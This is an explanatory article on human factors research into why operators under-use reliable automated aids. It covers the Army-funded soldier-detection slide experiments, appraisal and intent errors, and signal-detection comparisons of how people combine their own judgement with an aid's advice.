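# Why operators under-use reliable automation: appraisal errors and action biases in the soldier-detection experiments

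## The soldier-detection task and the ways a choice about automation can go wrong

Disuse of automation is an operator's failure to rely on an automated aid when relying on it would give the better expected result. Misuse is relying on an aid when the operator would do better without it. Both terms are used in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. They apply wherever a person can accept or reject a machine's help, as a pilot can with a flight computer or a gunner can with a device that identifies friendly vehicles.

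From the late 1990s, Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University and Hall Beck of Appalachian State University studied disuse with Linda Pierce of the US Army Research Laboratory and several colleagues. Their participants, mostly college students, looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain while a computer aid did the same. When offered a choice between their own answers and the aid's, most participants chose their own, even when the aid had made far fewer errors. They may have misjudged which was better, or they may have known the aid was better and still preferred their own answers. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because better information can correct a misjudgement but does little for someone who already knows the aid is better.

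### Friendly fire and the Army's interest

The Army's reason for funding such work dates to the 1991 Gulf War. Friendly fire accounted for about 24 percent of US fatalities in Operation Desert Storm, according to *Combat Identification Systems* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. That rate appeared very high compared with earlier conflicts. Army Technology, a trade publication, reports that friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 US battle deaths and wounded another 72 servicemen. In 61 percent of the incidents, ground forces had fired on other ground forces. Command failures, navigation errors and misidentified targets can all lead to such deaths, and an identification device might help prevent misidentification.

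The Army developed two combat identification systems. The Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS) was for gunners in vehicles, and Combat Identification for the Dismounted Soldier (CIDDS) was for soldiers on foot. In both, the shooter's device sent a signal towards the target, and a friendly target with matching equipment replied. Larsen (1994), in *Fratricide*, a monograph from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, describes BCIS as the first "identification friend or foe" device that the US Army used. According to GAO, the Army had committed $132.4 million to BCIS through fiscal year 2000 and eventually wanted 16,414 systems, but had not provided the $918.5 million they would require.

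A query returned one of two results. "Friend" was more than 99 percent reliable, but "unknown" was ambiguous because the target might be an enemy, a civilian, an ally without the equipment or a comrade whose equipment had failed. A gunner could kill someone on his own side by disregarding "friend" or by taking every "unknown" for an enemy. The device would therefore prevent deaths only if soldiers gave each result the right weight.

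There was some reason to doubt that they would. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, mentions interviews in which Gulf War soldiers spoke of turning off their automated systems. It doesn't give the number of soldiers, so the interviews show that this happened but little about how common it was. The report also disagrees with the usual engineering response, which is to make the aid more reliable and expect the human and machine to perform better together as a result. A 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods had found that the setting at which an automated monitor performs best alone is not always the setting at which it performs best with a human partner, so predictions of their joint performance have to account for what the person does with the machine's output.

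### The slide task

The experimenters needed a task in which they knew the right answers and could count the errors of both person and machine. They used photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. In a typical session, a participant saw about 200 of these slides on a computer screen, each for about three quarters of a second. Roughly half contained one soldier, in varying degrees of camouflage, and the rest showed only terrain.

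After the slide disappeared, participants indicated whether the soldier had been there, with no time limit. The instructions described reporting an absent soldier and missing a present one as equally serious errors. Participants then rated their confidence in their answer on a five-point scale from "highly confident" to "not at all confident".

Participants learned that the aid, called the contrast detector, was a computer routine that rapidly scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. If the routine found a soldier probable, it displayed "present" with a red circle; otherwise it displayed "absent" with a green one. The detector could be wrong either way, and the instructions made clear that it was not perfect. The task is simpler than the battlefield problem behind it, since the detector had no ambiguous "unknown" response and participants only had to find a human figure,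 without deciding whose side it was on.

The procedure had two versions, which differed in when the detector's verdict appeared. In one, participants saw the slide, then the verdict, and then answered. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, used this order with 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without a detector, and the others had one that was right about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. In the other version, participants answered and rated their confidence before they saw the verdict, and could not change their answer afterwards.

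This difference in timing separates two families of experiments. When participants see the detector's verdict first, they may use it as a shortcut instead of searching properly, a habit researchers call automation bias, and their answers then reflect both what they saw and what the detector reported. When the verdict comes after the participant has answered, it cannot affect that answer, so the experimenter ends the session with separate records of the participant's and the detector's errors on the same slides and can work out which was the better source. Reliance then has to be measured separately. The experimenters did this with a single decision after the last slide, when participants chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine a reward.

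### Disuse, misuse and the decision rule

The terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and automation*. Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

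"Over" and "under" imply a correct amount, which these definitions do not specify. Dzindolet and colleagues define it by what a rational decision maker would do, which is to rely on the aid only when doing so maximizes gains or minimizes losses. Disuse and misuse are departures from that policy. This standard affects how one reads older work. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. Suppose a condition is present in 10 of 1,000 cases, and an alarm detects 90 percent of real cases but also goes off in 10 percent of harmless ones. It will sound 108 times, and 99 of those will be false alarms. An operator who pays little attention to such an alarm may be neglecting automation, but whether that is a mistake depends on how harmful a missed case would be. The soldier-detection task largely avoids this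 complication by putting a soldier in about half of the slides.

For a choice between two sources of answers, the standard can be written out. The expected loss per slide from relying on either source is

The expected cost of errors in the soldier-detection task is (chance that a soldier is present × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (chance that no soldier is present × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm).

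When both errors have the same cost, as the slide task's instructions stipulated, the expression reduces to that cost multiplied by the overall error rate. The participant should therefore rely on the aid when its error rate is lower than their own. If the detector has erred on 20 of 200 slides and the participant on 40, the participant should use the detector's answers, regardless of confidence or pride in their own eyesight.

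Counting errors is not enough when one kind of error is worse than the other. For example, on 100 slides with a soldier and 100 without, the aid might miss 15 soldiers and raise 5 false alarms, while the person misses 5 and raises 25. The aid makes 20 errors and the person 30, so the aid is the better choice if both kinds of error are equally bad. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted totals are 50 for the aid and 40 for the person, which makes the person the better choice. Misses and false alarms are also not equally bad for soldiers deciding whether to fire, so they would need to weight the errors before comparing totals.

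The rule also applies only when the participant takes all the answers from one source. A participant who sees the detector's verdict on each slide before answering can trust a clear sighting, follow the detector on doubtful slides, and perhaps do better than either source alone. Disuse and misuse are harder to measure in that setting. There, the experimenters defined misuse as the probability that the participant errs when the detector is wrong, and disuse as the probability that the participant errs when the detector is right.

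Neither probability quite matches the definition in terms of expected results. A participant who ignored the detector and erred on a fifth of all slides would score about .20 on both measures, without relying on the aid at all. A participant who sensibly follows a 90 percent accurate detector will err on some of the slides where it errs, and those slides count towards misuse even though the decision to follow it was sound. The gap between the two probabilities is more informative than either one alone, because relying on the detector raises the misuse figure and lowers the disuse figure.

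### Three ways to choose wrongly

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) proposed a model of what they call automation usage decisions, in which a person can either rely on automation or use a manual or less advanced means. The operator has to notice that there are two options, estimate how good each one is, and then select one. According to the model, the operator can go wrong at any of these steps.

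A recognition error occurs when the operator does not realise that both alternatives are available. A clerk who adds up columns by hand, unaware that the software has a function for it, makes this error. Such errors may well be common in workplaces, but they can hardly arise at the final decision in the soldier-detection experiments, because the experimenter presents both options and asks the participant to choose.

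An appraisal error occurs when the operator knows about both options but misjudges how well one or both of them perform. Dzindolet and colleagues define the perceived utility of the aid as the operator's estimate of the aid's reliability compared with the estimate of his or her own. Even if both estimates are badly off, the operator can still choose correctly by ranking the two in the right order. In the earlier example, the participant made 40 errors and the detector made 20. If the participant believes the figures are 30 and 10, both beliefs are wrong, but the participant still correctly chooses the detector. If the participant believes they are 25 and 30, the choice is wrong too, because the detector seems less accurate.

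Participants can easily make the harmful kind of mistake in this task. Those who are not told which answers were correct see only whether the detector agreed with them. Because there are only two possible answers, a disagreement shows that exactly one of them was wrong, but not which one. A participant who felt sure of having seen a soldier will tend to blame the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues expect self-serving bias, the general tendency to overrate one's own performance, to make this more likely.

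In the remaining failure, described by Beck and colleagues, operators notice both options and rank them correctly, but knowingly choose the one with the lower expected outcome. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest several motives, including the feeling of control that comes with relying on oneself and a sense of moral obligation to do so. One could object that a participant who gives up a small reward for the satisfaction of having earned it has made no error. That is a fair point about a laboratory reward, but it has much less force where other people suffer the consequences of a wrong answer, as they do when a gunner overrides a "friend" signal. In any case, the decision rule counts only correct answers and errors.

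A participant who turns down the better aid may have misjudged which option was better or knowingly chosen the worse one, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. To tell these errors apart, an experimenter has to find out or control what the participant believed when choosing. The obvious method is to announce both error counts beforehand. A participant who still refuses the better aid has apparently made the second kind of error, but one who doubts the count, or expects to do better on the next slides than on the last 200, is still misjudging.

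In 2002, Beck and colleagues used the term "action error" for errors that operators make knowingly, but later work uses "intent error". *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2015), a graduate thesis that Beck supervised, applies the newer term to an operator who knowingly chooses the option with the lower probability of success. The newer term is clearer because recognition and appraisal errors also end in a wrong action.

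The term "action bias" keeps the older word. In these experiments it means a leaning towards one option that takes effect after the operator has judged performance, and so produces intent errors. Elsewhere in psychology and economics, it means a preference for doing something over doing nothing, as when an investor trades in a falling market although waiting would serve better. That meaning doesn't fit the reward decision in the slide task, because choosing one's own answers takes the same effort as choosing the detector's, and neither choice amounts to doing nothing.

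## The first experiments: choosing one's own score over a better machine's

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) published three experiments in the journal *Human Factors*. Nearly 275 students at Cameron University took part, each in only one experiment. Some worked with the contrast detector, and others with a human aid, meaning the answers of another participant. This let the experimenters check whether people were wary of machines in particular or of any answers but their own. The team had submitted the work for publication in 1999, and Dzindolet and colleagues described the procedure and many of the results in their 2001 Army report.

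### What students expected of the machine

In one experiment, before students had seen their aid do anything, they estimated how many errors it would make. Half expected to work through 200 slides with the contrast detector's output, and half with the previous participant's answers. The instructions warned both groups that the aid was not perfect.

On average, the students predicted that the detector would make 14.19 errors and the human aid 46.17, which meant they expected the detector to be right on nearly 93 percent of the slides and the human aid on 77 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so they expected the machine to be nearly perfect and a fellow student to be fairly modestly skilled. Their confidence in the machine somewhat surprised the researchers, because a 1973 study by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry had found that people's first expectations of automation tended to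 be negative.

Dzindolet and colleagues call this optimism a "bias toward automation". It is separate from automation bias, the habit of using an aid's answer as a shortcut, and a person could have one without the other. The students had no record of the detector's performance, so their estimates presumably came from general beliefs about computers. They also compared the machine with a stranger. A student who expects 46 errors from a stranger may expect far fewer from himself, and the reward decision depends on how he compares himself with the machine.

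### The choice of whose answers would earn the coupons

The other two experiments used the version of the slide task in which participants answered and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's answer. After the 200 slides, the experimenters told some participants how many errors they and their aid had made, and told the rest nothing. They then offered everyone $0.50 in student union cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials. Participants had to choose whether to use their own answers or the aid's for those trials, and then justify the choice in writing.

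*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports that the ten trials came from the 200 that participants had just completed. Both sets of answers already existed, so the hope of doing better on future slides could not explain self-reliance. The choice could depend only on what participants believed about the two scores and on any preference for one source over the other.

Most participants chose their own answers, which the researchers call self-reliance. Among those who had learned that the detector far outperformed them, 81 percent did so, according to Dzindolet and colleagues, who took the figure from the 1999 manuscript. In the published version, they describe the overall result as "a bias for human operators to rely on themselves" and report that participants were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones.

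Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck presented an early replication with a similar result at a psychology conference in 1999. Their participants learned that the aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, and 67 percent still disregarded its answers.

If participants had believed the counts and cared only about coupons, they would always have chosen the better aid, and the rate of self-reliance would have been zero. A group that paid no attention and chose at random would have produced a rate near 50 percent. The observed rates of 81 and 67 percent are higher than both figures, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation, and something was drawing participants towards their own answers. Participants refused the far superior aid more often than the one that made half as many errors as they did, which is the opposite of what one might expect. But the samples were different, and the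 reward in this group of experiments was sometimes coupons and sometimes extra course credit, so the gap is weak evidence of how people respond to the size of the aid's lead.

According to Du and colleagues' summary of the results, participants who knew the aid's error total rated its performance more favourably than those who did not, whether the aid was human or automated. A follow-up by Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce in 2000 found that feedback about the detector's superior performance, given after each trial, at the end, or both, also reduced disuse. Some of the self-reliance must therefore have come from misjudgement. The information was not enough for the 81 percent, and researchers later ran experiments with scenario training to try to find out why.

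The tendency also appears in other laboratories and after the 1990s. Riley had found in 1996 that students favoured manual operation over automated control even when doing so was clearly not the best strategy. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. According to its subtitle, operators use such aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

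### What self-reliance cost the participants

An invented example shows what was at stake. Suppose a participant has made 60 errors on the 200 slides and the detector has made 30. The participant is right 70 percent of the time and the detector 85 percent. With ten paid trials at $0.50 each, the expected earnings are

own answers: 10 × 0.70 × $0.50 = $3.50

detector's answers: 10 × 0.85 × $0.50 = $4.25

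Self-reliance therefore costs this participant $0.75 on average, or one and a half correct answers.

The participant might suspect that the detector had merely been lucky. The usual check is to compare the difference in error rates, 0.15, with its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.041

The difference is about 3.7 times that size, and luck very rarely produces so large a gap between two equally good sources. Even if luck had produced it, the participant's choice would not be justified, because the ten paid trials come from the same 200 slides and a lead on those slides is worth as many coupons whether it comes from luck or skill.

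With only ten trials drawn, though, the worse source can come out ahead. If the two sources err independently, the participant will be right and the detector wrong on 21 slides, and the reverse will be true on 51. On the other 128 slides, both will be right or both wrong, so the choice makes no difference. The participant beats the detector only if the ten trials include more of the 21 slides than of the 51, which happens in about 13 percent of draws. The two tie in about 16 percent, and the detector wins in the remaining 71 percent.

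A participant could plausibly hope to beat the detector, but should have picked it regardless of their appetite for risk, because it has the better chance of reaching any given number of correct answers. For example, it gets at least nine of the ten right in about 54 percent of draws, compared with 14 percent for the participant.

The sum involved is small, however, and the experiments do not distinguish a mild preference for earning the reward oneself from a refusal that no amount of money could change. They show that most people chose their own score when doing so cost them little, but they do not measure how much money people would have given up to do it.

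The experimenters did not vary the reward, but Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse. Elsewhere in the same report, they argue that people work harder when an outcome matters more and are then less willing to leave the job to an aid, so disuse may be the greater danger in combat. This need not contradict the first prediction, because it depends on the effort people put into a task while doing it, and participants made the coupon decision after all the work was over. At that point, a larger reward could only have increased what they stood to lose by choosing their own answers, so the first prediction is more plausible for this choice.

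### How participants could overrate themselves

Participants who received no error counts had to form their own impression of the two scores. Dzindolet and colleagues hypothesized that self-serving bias would distort this impression, and cited findings from social psychology in support. For example, people exaggerate their contribution to a group's product, overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time, and are overconfident in negotiations. These findings make overestimation likely in the slide task too, but they come from other settings.

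In the example, the participant would need to overestimate their own accuracy only a little to think they were better than the detector. Only the 72 slides on which the two disagreed affect which of them is better. The participant was right on 21 of these, but would need to believe they were right on at least 37, a little over half, to conclude that their own answers were better. Anyone who blamed the detector for most of the doubtful cases would reach that conclusion, even while admitting to dozens of errors and thinking well of the machine.

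Operators seem to decide whether to use automation by comparing its ability with their own. Lee and Moray showed this in the early 1990s with participants who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days and could assign each of three subsystems to manual or automatic control. Participants also rarely changed an assignment within a session, even after a subsystem had failed. Making an aid more reliable will therefore not persuade people to use it until they believe it performs better than they do.

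Overestimation explains much less once the experimenters have announced both totals. Participants who have been told that they made 60 errors and the detector made 30 can no longer count disputed slides in their own favor. They can still doubt the totals, and the results don't rule out that some did. But that would mean disbelieving the experimenter, which is a much stronger assumption than that they remembered their own performance too favorably.

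### The reasons participants wrote down

The written justifications are the most direct evidence of what participants were thinking, and they point to both appraisal errors and action biases. In one of the experiments, 23 percent of participants explained their disuse by writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves. The most natural reading is that they made an appraisal error in Beck and colleagues' scheme, wrongly ranking their own performance above the aid's. But "trust" is ambiguous, since someone may accept that the detector made fewer errors and still feel uneasy about letting it determine their reward.

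A larger share, 71 percent, wrote that they would not earn any more by relying on the aid. They were correct, since their feedback had shown the aid making about as many errors as they did. When the error totals are equal, both options have the same expected reward, so choosing oneself is neither an appraisal error nor an intent error. It therefore doesn't count as disuse, and the 71 percent are not evidence that people reject better machines.

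This justification is still curious, because it would equally support choosing the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues noticed this and suggested that self-reliance gives people an illusion of control. The psychologist Ellen Langer had found that people will behave illogically to obtain that illusion. A simpler possibility is that participants started from their own answers and asked only whether they had a reason to abandon them. On either account, the students favoured themselves, which did them no harm when they and the aid were tied. The same preference would produce intent errors if it persisted when the aid was ahead.

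The clearest action reasons concerned duty. Some participants felt obliged to stand by their own work whatever the scores. One preferred a reward based on their own performance because "it seems more 'fair' to me", and another thought that anything earned should depend "on how well I did or didn't do". Both reasons would apply even if the aid had made no errors. Among participants with a human aid, 24 (44 percent) gave a reason of this kind, compared with 9 (17 percent) of those with an automated aid. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

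Participants wrote all these statements after choosing, when the experimenter had asked them to justify their choice, so they may have given a respectable reason instead of their real one. "It would not be fair" sounds better than "I am sure I was right and the computer was wrong". The setting also invited talk of fairness, because a coupon for each correct answer looks like a prize for performance, and many people would hesitate to collect a prize for someone else's work. A gunner deciding whether to believe an identification device is not collecting a prize, so this motive may be weaker outside the laboratory.

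However, participants cited duty far more often when the alternative was another student's work than when it was a computer's. This difference would be expected if they really felt a duty, because relying on a classmate's effort resembles cheating in a way that using a machine does not. Participants with the detector may also have had less need to mention duty because they had a more obvious reason to give, such as the detector's mistakes.

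If a sense of duty were the main cause of self-reliance, participants should have rejected human aids more often than automated ones. Dzindolet and colleagues found that participants rejected automated aids more often. Duty may well have contributed to self-reliance in general, but something else must have caused the extra reluctance to use the machine.

### From near-perfect machines to rejected ones

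When choosing, participants were more inclined to disuse the detector than a human aid. This is puzzling because the students had expected the detector to make less than a third as many errors.

Dzindolet and colleagues explain this with what they call a "perfect automation" schema, a mental template that leads people to expect near-perfect performance from a machine. People with this schema find a machine's errors striking, whereas they expect errors from another person. If each kind of aid made 30 errors in 200 slides, the detector would have made more than twice the 14 errors that the students predicted, and the human aid about a third fewer than the predicted 46. The students would then be disappointed by the detector and pleasantly surprised by the human aid, even though both performed equally well. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003)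 went on to examine how trust in an aid falls after people see it make mistakes.

Participants without feedback could not tell when the detector was wrong, but they could see when it disagreed with them, which may have had much the same effect. In the earlier example there were 72 disagreements. A participant who expected the detector to make 14 errors could keep that belief only by accepting at least 58 errors of their own. Anyone who thought their own eyesight was reasonably good would find it easier to conclude that the detector was less accurate than they had expected. On this view, high expectations of the machine make people more likely to reject it, because those expectations are harder to reconcile with frequent disagreement.

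The researchers proposed the schema to reconcile two results they already had, so these experiments cannot also test it. The schema can explain why participants treated the detector more harshly than the human aid, but not why they preferred their own answers to either one. That preference is consistent with the initial estimates, which compared a machine with another person, because someone can rate a machine above other people and themselves above both. The preference has also appeared elsewhere. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what the participants believed was another person, and found high disuse of both.

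## When the aid answers first: over-reliance, or too little reliance?

In the coupon experiments, participants saw the detector's verdict only after they had answered. Dzindolet and colleagues also ran the slide task with the verdict shown first, and reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that students relied on the detector too much. If both conclusions hold, whether people rely on the detector too much or too little depends on when it gives its answer, and a remedy for one problem could make the other worse. But the students may have given the detector too little weight in both versions, and the measure of misuse may have hidden this when the verdict came first.

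### The evidence for over-reliance

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports the main experiment in which the detector gave its verdict first. Students who had a detector learned early in the session how reliable it was. Their probability of error was .27 on slides where the detector was wrong and .13 on slides where it was right, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. The pattern held whether the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

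The experimenters used these two probabilities to measure misuse and disuse, and by this measure misuse was about twice as common. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed misuse to automation bias, a term Mosier and Skitka coined in 1996. The idea is that weighing evidence takes effort, and a ready-made answer lets people avoid it. In the extreme case they adopt the machine's answer at once, while in milder cases they still think about the problem but give the answer too much weight. Layton, Smith and McCoy had found something like the milder form in 1994, when pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none.

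The Army report opens with a fatal example. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. Two beacons had very similar codes, and the computer listed the one at Bogotá first. The crew chose the first entry out of habit. The aircraft turned back towards Bogotá and crashed into a mountain.

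Dzindolet and colleagues used automation bias to reconcile their two sets of results. When the aid gives its verdict first, people can use it as a shortcut, which leads to misuse. If the verdict comes only after they have answered, they can no longer do this and tend to disuse the aid, as in the coupon experiments. Dzindolet and colleagues called this evidence indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies. They acknowledged that automation bias could not explain why operators sometimes ignore warnings that arrive before they act, since people who use advice as a shortcut should not be ignoring it.

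A further difficulty is that the slide had already disappeared when the verdict came up, so the verdict could not replace searching the photograph. At most, students who expected help might have searched less carefully or given up on interpreting what they had seen. They also had only one task and unlimited time to answer. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people relied too much on an automated monitor when they also had two tasks to perform by hand, but not when monitoring was their only task. The slide task is closer to the second situation, where there is little pressure to save effort.

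### What the misuse measure counts

A participant who is right on 80 percent of slides unaided would halve their errors by always copying a detector that is right on 90 percent. But always copying it would also give them a misuse score of 1.00 and a disuse score of zero, so a sensible policy would count as the most extreme misuse possible.

The two probabilities also don't show how many errors of each kind people make, because that depends on how often the detector is wrong. The 90 percent detector would give wrong advice on about 23 of the 226 slides and correct advice on 203. At the reported rates, a student would make about 6 errors when the advice was wrong and 26 when it was correct, so most of the mistakes would come from contradicting correct advice. With the 60 percent detector, a student would make more errors when the advice was wrong (about 24) than when it was correct (about 18).

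The contrast between the two versions of the task is also weaker than it looks, because the same attitude to the detector could produce misuse in one and disuse in the other. Reliance shows in each answer when the detector's verdict comes first, but only in a single all-or-nothing choice at the end when the verdict comes last. In the first version, someone who trusts the detector somewhat but trusts their own eyes more would let it settle doubtful cases. They would then err more often when it is wrong, which counts as misuse. In the second version, the same person would choose their own score over the detector's, which counts as disuse if the detector was better.

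Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes an MIT study of skin disease diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to an AI aid even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. AI assistance generally made both groups more accurate. A non-expert who cannot tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones may do best to follow it every time, so following it when it is wrong does not by itself show over-reliance. To show over-reliance, researchers have to compare people with someone who makes the best possible use of the same advice.

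### How an ideal user would treat the advice

Signal detection theory, the standard account of how observers tell a target from its background, provides such a comparison. It represents the impression a slide leaves as a number, *x*, which is higher when the slide seems more likely to contain a soldier. Impressions vary, so the values of *x* form one bell curve for slides with a soldier and another for empty slides. The observer's sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. An observer with a *d′* of zero is guessing, and one with a *d′* of 5 is almost never wrong.

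If the centres are at +*d′*/2 and −*d′*/2, soldiers appear on half the slides, and both kinds of error are equally bad, an unaided observer should answer "present" whenever *x* is above zero. With a *d′* of 2, this observer errs on about 16 percent of slides.

Now let an aid with reliability *r* announce "present" before the observer answers. If the aid is equally accurate on both kinds of slide, its announcement makes the odds of a soldier *r*/(1 − *r*) to 1. For a 90 percent aid that is 9 to 1. The observer's own impression multiplies those odds by *e* raised to the power *d′x*, provided that the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the observer's. The observer should answer "present" when the combined odds exceed 1:

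*r*/(1 − *r*) × e^(*d′x*) > 1

Taking logarithms and dividing by *d′* gives

*x* > −ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) / *d′*

So the threshold should drop by *t* = ln(*r*/(1 − *r*))/*d′* after "present" and rise by the same amount after "absent". The shift should be larger when the aid is more reliable, or when the observer is less sensitive and so has weaker evidence to set against the advice. *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* uses the same relation between odds, sensitivity and threshold.

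The error rates follow from the shift. Write Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Then

errors when the aid is wrong = Φ(*t* − *d′*/2)

errors when the aid is right = Φ(−*t* − *d′*/2)

For an observer with a *d′* of 2, these formulas give the following results.

| Reliability of the aid | Ideal shift | Errors when the aid is wrong | Errors when the aid is right | Errors overall |
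|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.20 | 21% | 11% | 15% |
| 75% | 0.55 | 33% | 6% | 13% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 54% | 2% | 7% |

The ideal user of the 90 percent aid errs on more than half of the slides where the aid is wrong. By relying on the aid this much, the user makes almost no errors on the other nine tenths of the slides, and fewer errors overall than either the aid or the unaided observer would make alone. Relying on the aid less would prevent some errors on the slides where it is wrong, but would add even more on the slides where it is right.

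### Reading the students' results against the ideal

The gap between an ideal user's two error rates widens as the aid improves. For the observer in the table, the gap is 10 percentage points with the 60 percent aid, 27 with the 75 percent aid and 52 with the 90 percent aid. The students' gap was 14 points, and Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students relied more on the more reliable detectors. The students seem to have used the poorest detector well and the best one far too little.

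That comparison assumes a *d′* of 2, but the students may have been better or worse than that. Whether the detector helped or hurt them depends on how often they would have erred without it. If they would have erred on 13 percent of slides, correct advice did them no good and wrong advice doubled their errors, which would be strong evidence that the detector had made them careless. If they would have erred on 27 percent, correct advice halved their errors and wrong advice did no harm. Some of the 91 students worked without a detector and could provide this baseline, but the comparison of .27 with .13 leaves them out.

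If advice did nothing except move the threshold, the formulas for the two rates would have two unknowns, and solving them would give a *d′* of 1.74, an unaided error rate of 19 percent and a threshold shift of 0.26. For an observer with that sensitivity, the ideal shift would be 0.23 with the 60 percent detector, 0.63 with the 75 percent detector and 1.26 with the 90 percent detector. On this assumption, the students treated every detector roughly as though it were right 61 percent of the time, which is about right for the 60 percent detector but far too low for the 90 percent one.

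A student who behaved this way with the 90 percent detector would err on about 14 percent of slides, compared with 10 percent for a student who always copied it and 8 percent for the ideal user. Relying on the detector more would have produced fewer errors, so "misuse" is the wrong name for this behavior.

The calculation applies one set of averages to students who surely differed, and it assumes that the detector's mistakes did not fall mainly on slides that people also found hard. If they did, students would have erred more on those slides even without advice, and the detector's true influence would be even smaller. The experimenters also derived error rates from the area under a curve based on signal detection theory, so .27 and .13 may not be simple proportions of wrong answers. Treating them as areas lowers the implied reliability to about 56 percent and strengthens the case for under-use.

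Advice may also change how hard people look, as well as where they set their threshold. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* examined this in a simulated air traffic task, where 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, either alone or with a 90 percent reliable aid. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate and impaired their response times. In the model that fitted their behaviour, advice holds back the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, and people still need some evidence from the display before they can answer. So people can make extra errors after wrong advice even when they haven't stopped looking.

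### How far people fall short when their own ability is known

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested each participant with and without an aid. Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether random-dot images contained more orange or more blue. Each dot had only a 52 percent chance of being the majority colour. The aid's answer, which was right 93 percent of the time, appeared one second before the image. Participants knew how reliable the aid was and learned after each trial whether their own answer had been correct.

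Without the aid, participants were wrong on about 15 or 16 percent of trials, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 2. With it, they were wrong on about 10 percent. The aid alone would have been wrong on only 7 percent, so the average participant would have done better by copying it. Someone with the same eyesight who made ideal use of the aid would have been wrong on about 5 percent, so participants got roughly half of the improvement the aid could have given them.

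The experimenters compared this performance with seven strategies for combining two opinions. The table gives the sensitivity each strategy would have produced minus the sensitivity participants achieved, with all three experiments combined. A positive number means participants did worse than the strategy.

| Strategy | What the operator does | Difference in *d′* |
|---|---|---:|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sources' strength of evidence and favours the more sensitive source | +1.00 |
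| Uniform weighting | Averages the two equally | +0.92 |
| Ideal threshold shift | Moves the threshold as far as the aid's reliability warrants | +0.69 |
| No only if both say no | Answers "yes" if either source does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Uses only the more sensitive source | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Takes the aid's side in 93 percent of disagreements, at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement at random | −0.27 |

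The coin flip was the only strategy that participants clearly outperformed. Their overall sensitivity was closest to probability matching, but they probably weren't using that strategy, because it would have made them agree with the aid much more often than they did. When the experimenters fitted a model in which participants moved their threshold, the average shift was 0.54 in one direction and 0.60 in the other, compared with an ideal of 1.19 in both. Participants moved towards the advice, but only about half as far as they should have. This is direct evidence for the fault that the 2001 figures only suggest.

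In two of the experiments the aid also rated the strength of its own evidence, for example "Orange 2.14". Participants could have followed the aid when the rating was high and trusted the image when it was low, but those who saw ratings did no better than those who didn't. A scoring system that gave five points for each correct answer and deducted five for each error didn't produce a credible improvement either. Larger rewards might still have an effect, but these experiments make it unlikely that participants were merely failing to try.

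The data were equally consistent with participants ignoring the aid on some trials and accepting its verdict outright on others, without adjusting a threshold. When the evidence in the image is strong, people who adjust a threshold should tend to overrule the aid, whereas people who defer on random trials should defer as often as before. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the threshold account because the alternative required deference rates to be spread almost evenly from never to always.

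Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) followed this up with two experiments in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. Participants classified numerical readings that were either easier or harder to tell apart, and the researchers fitted three models to their answers. The best model was a mixture in which people sometimes moved their threshold too little and sometimes simply took the aid's answer. This suggests that automation bias plays a modest part. An operator may copy the aid without thought on some trials and still benefit too little from it over the whole session.

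### Why better aids leave more unused

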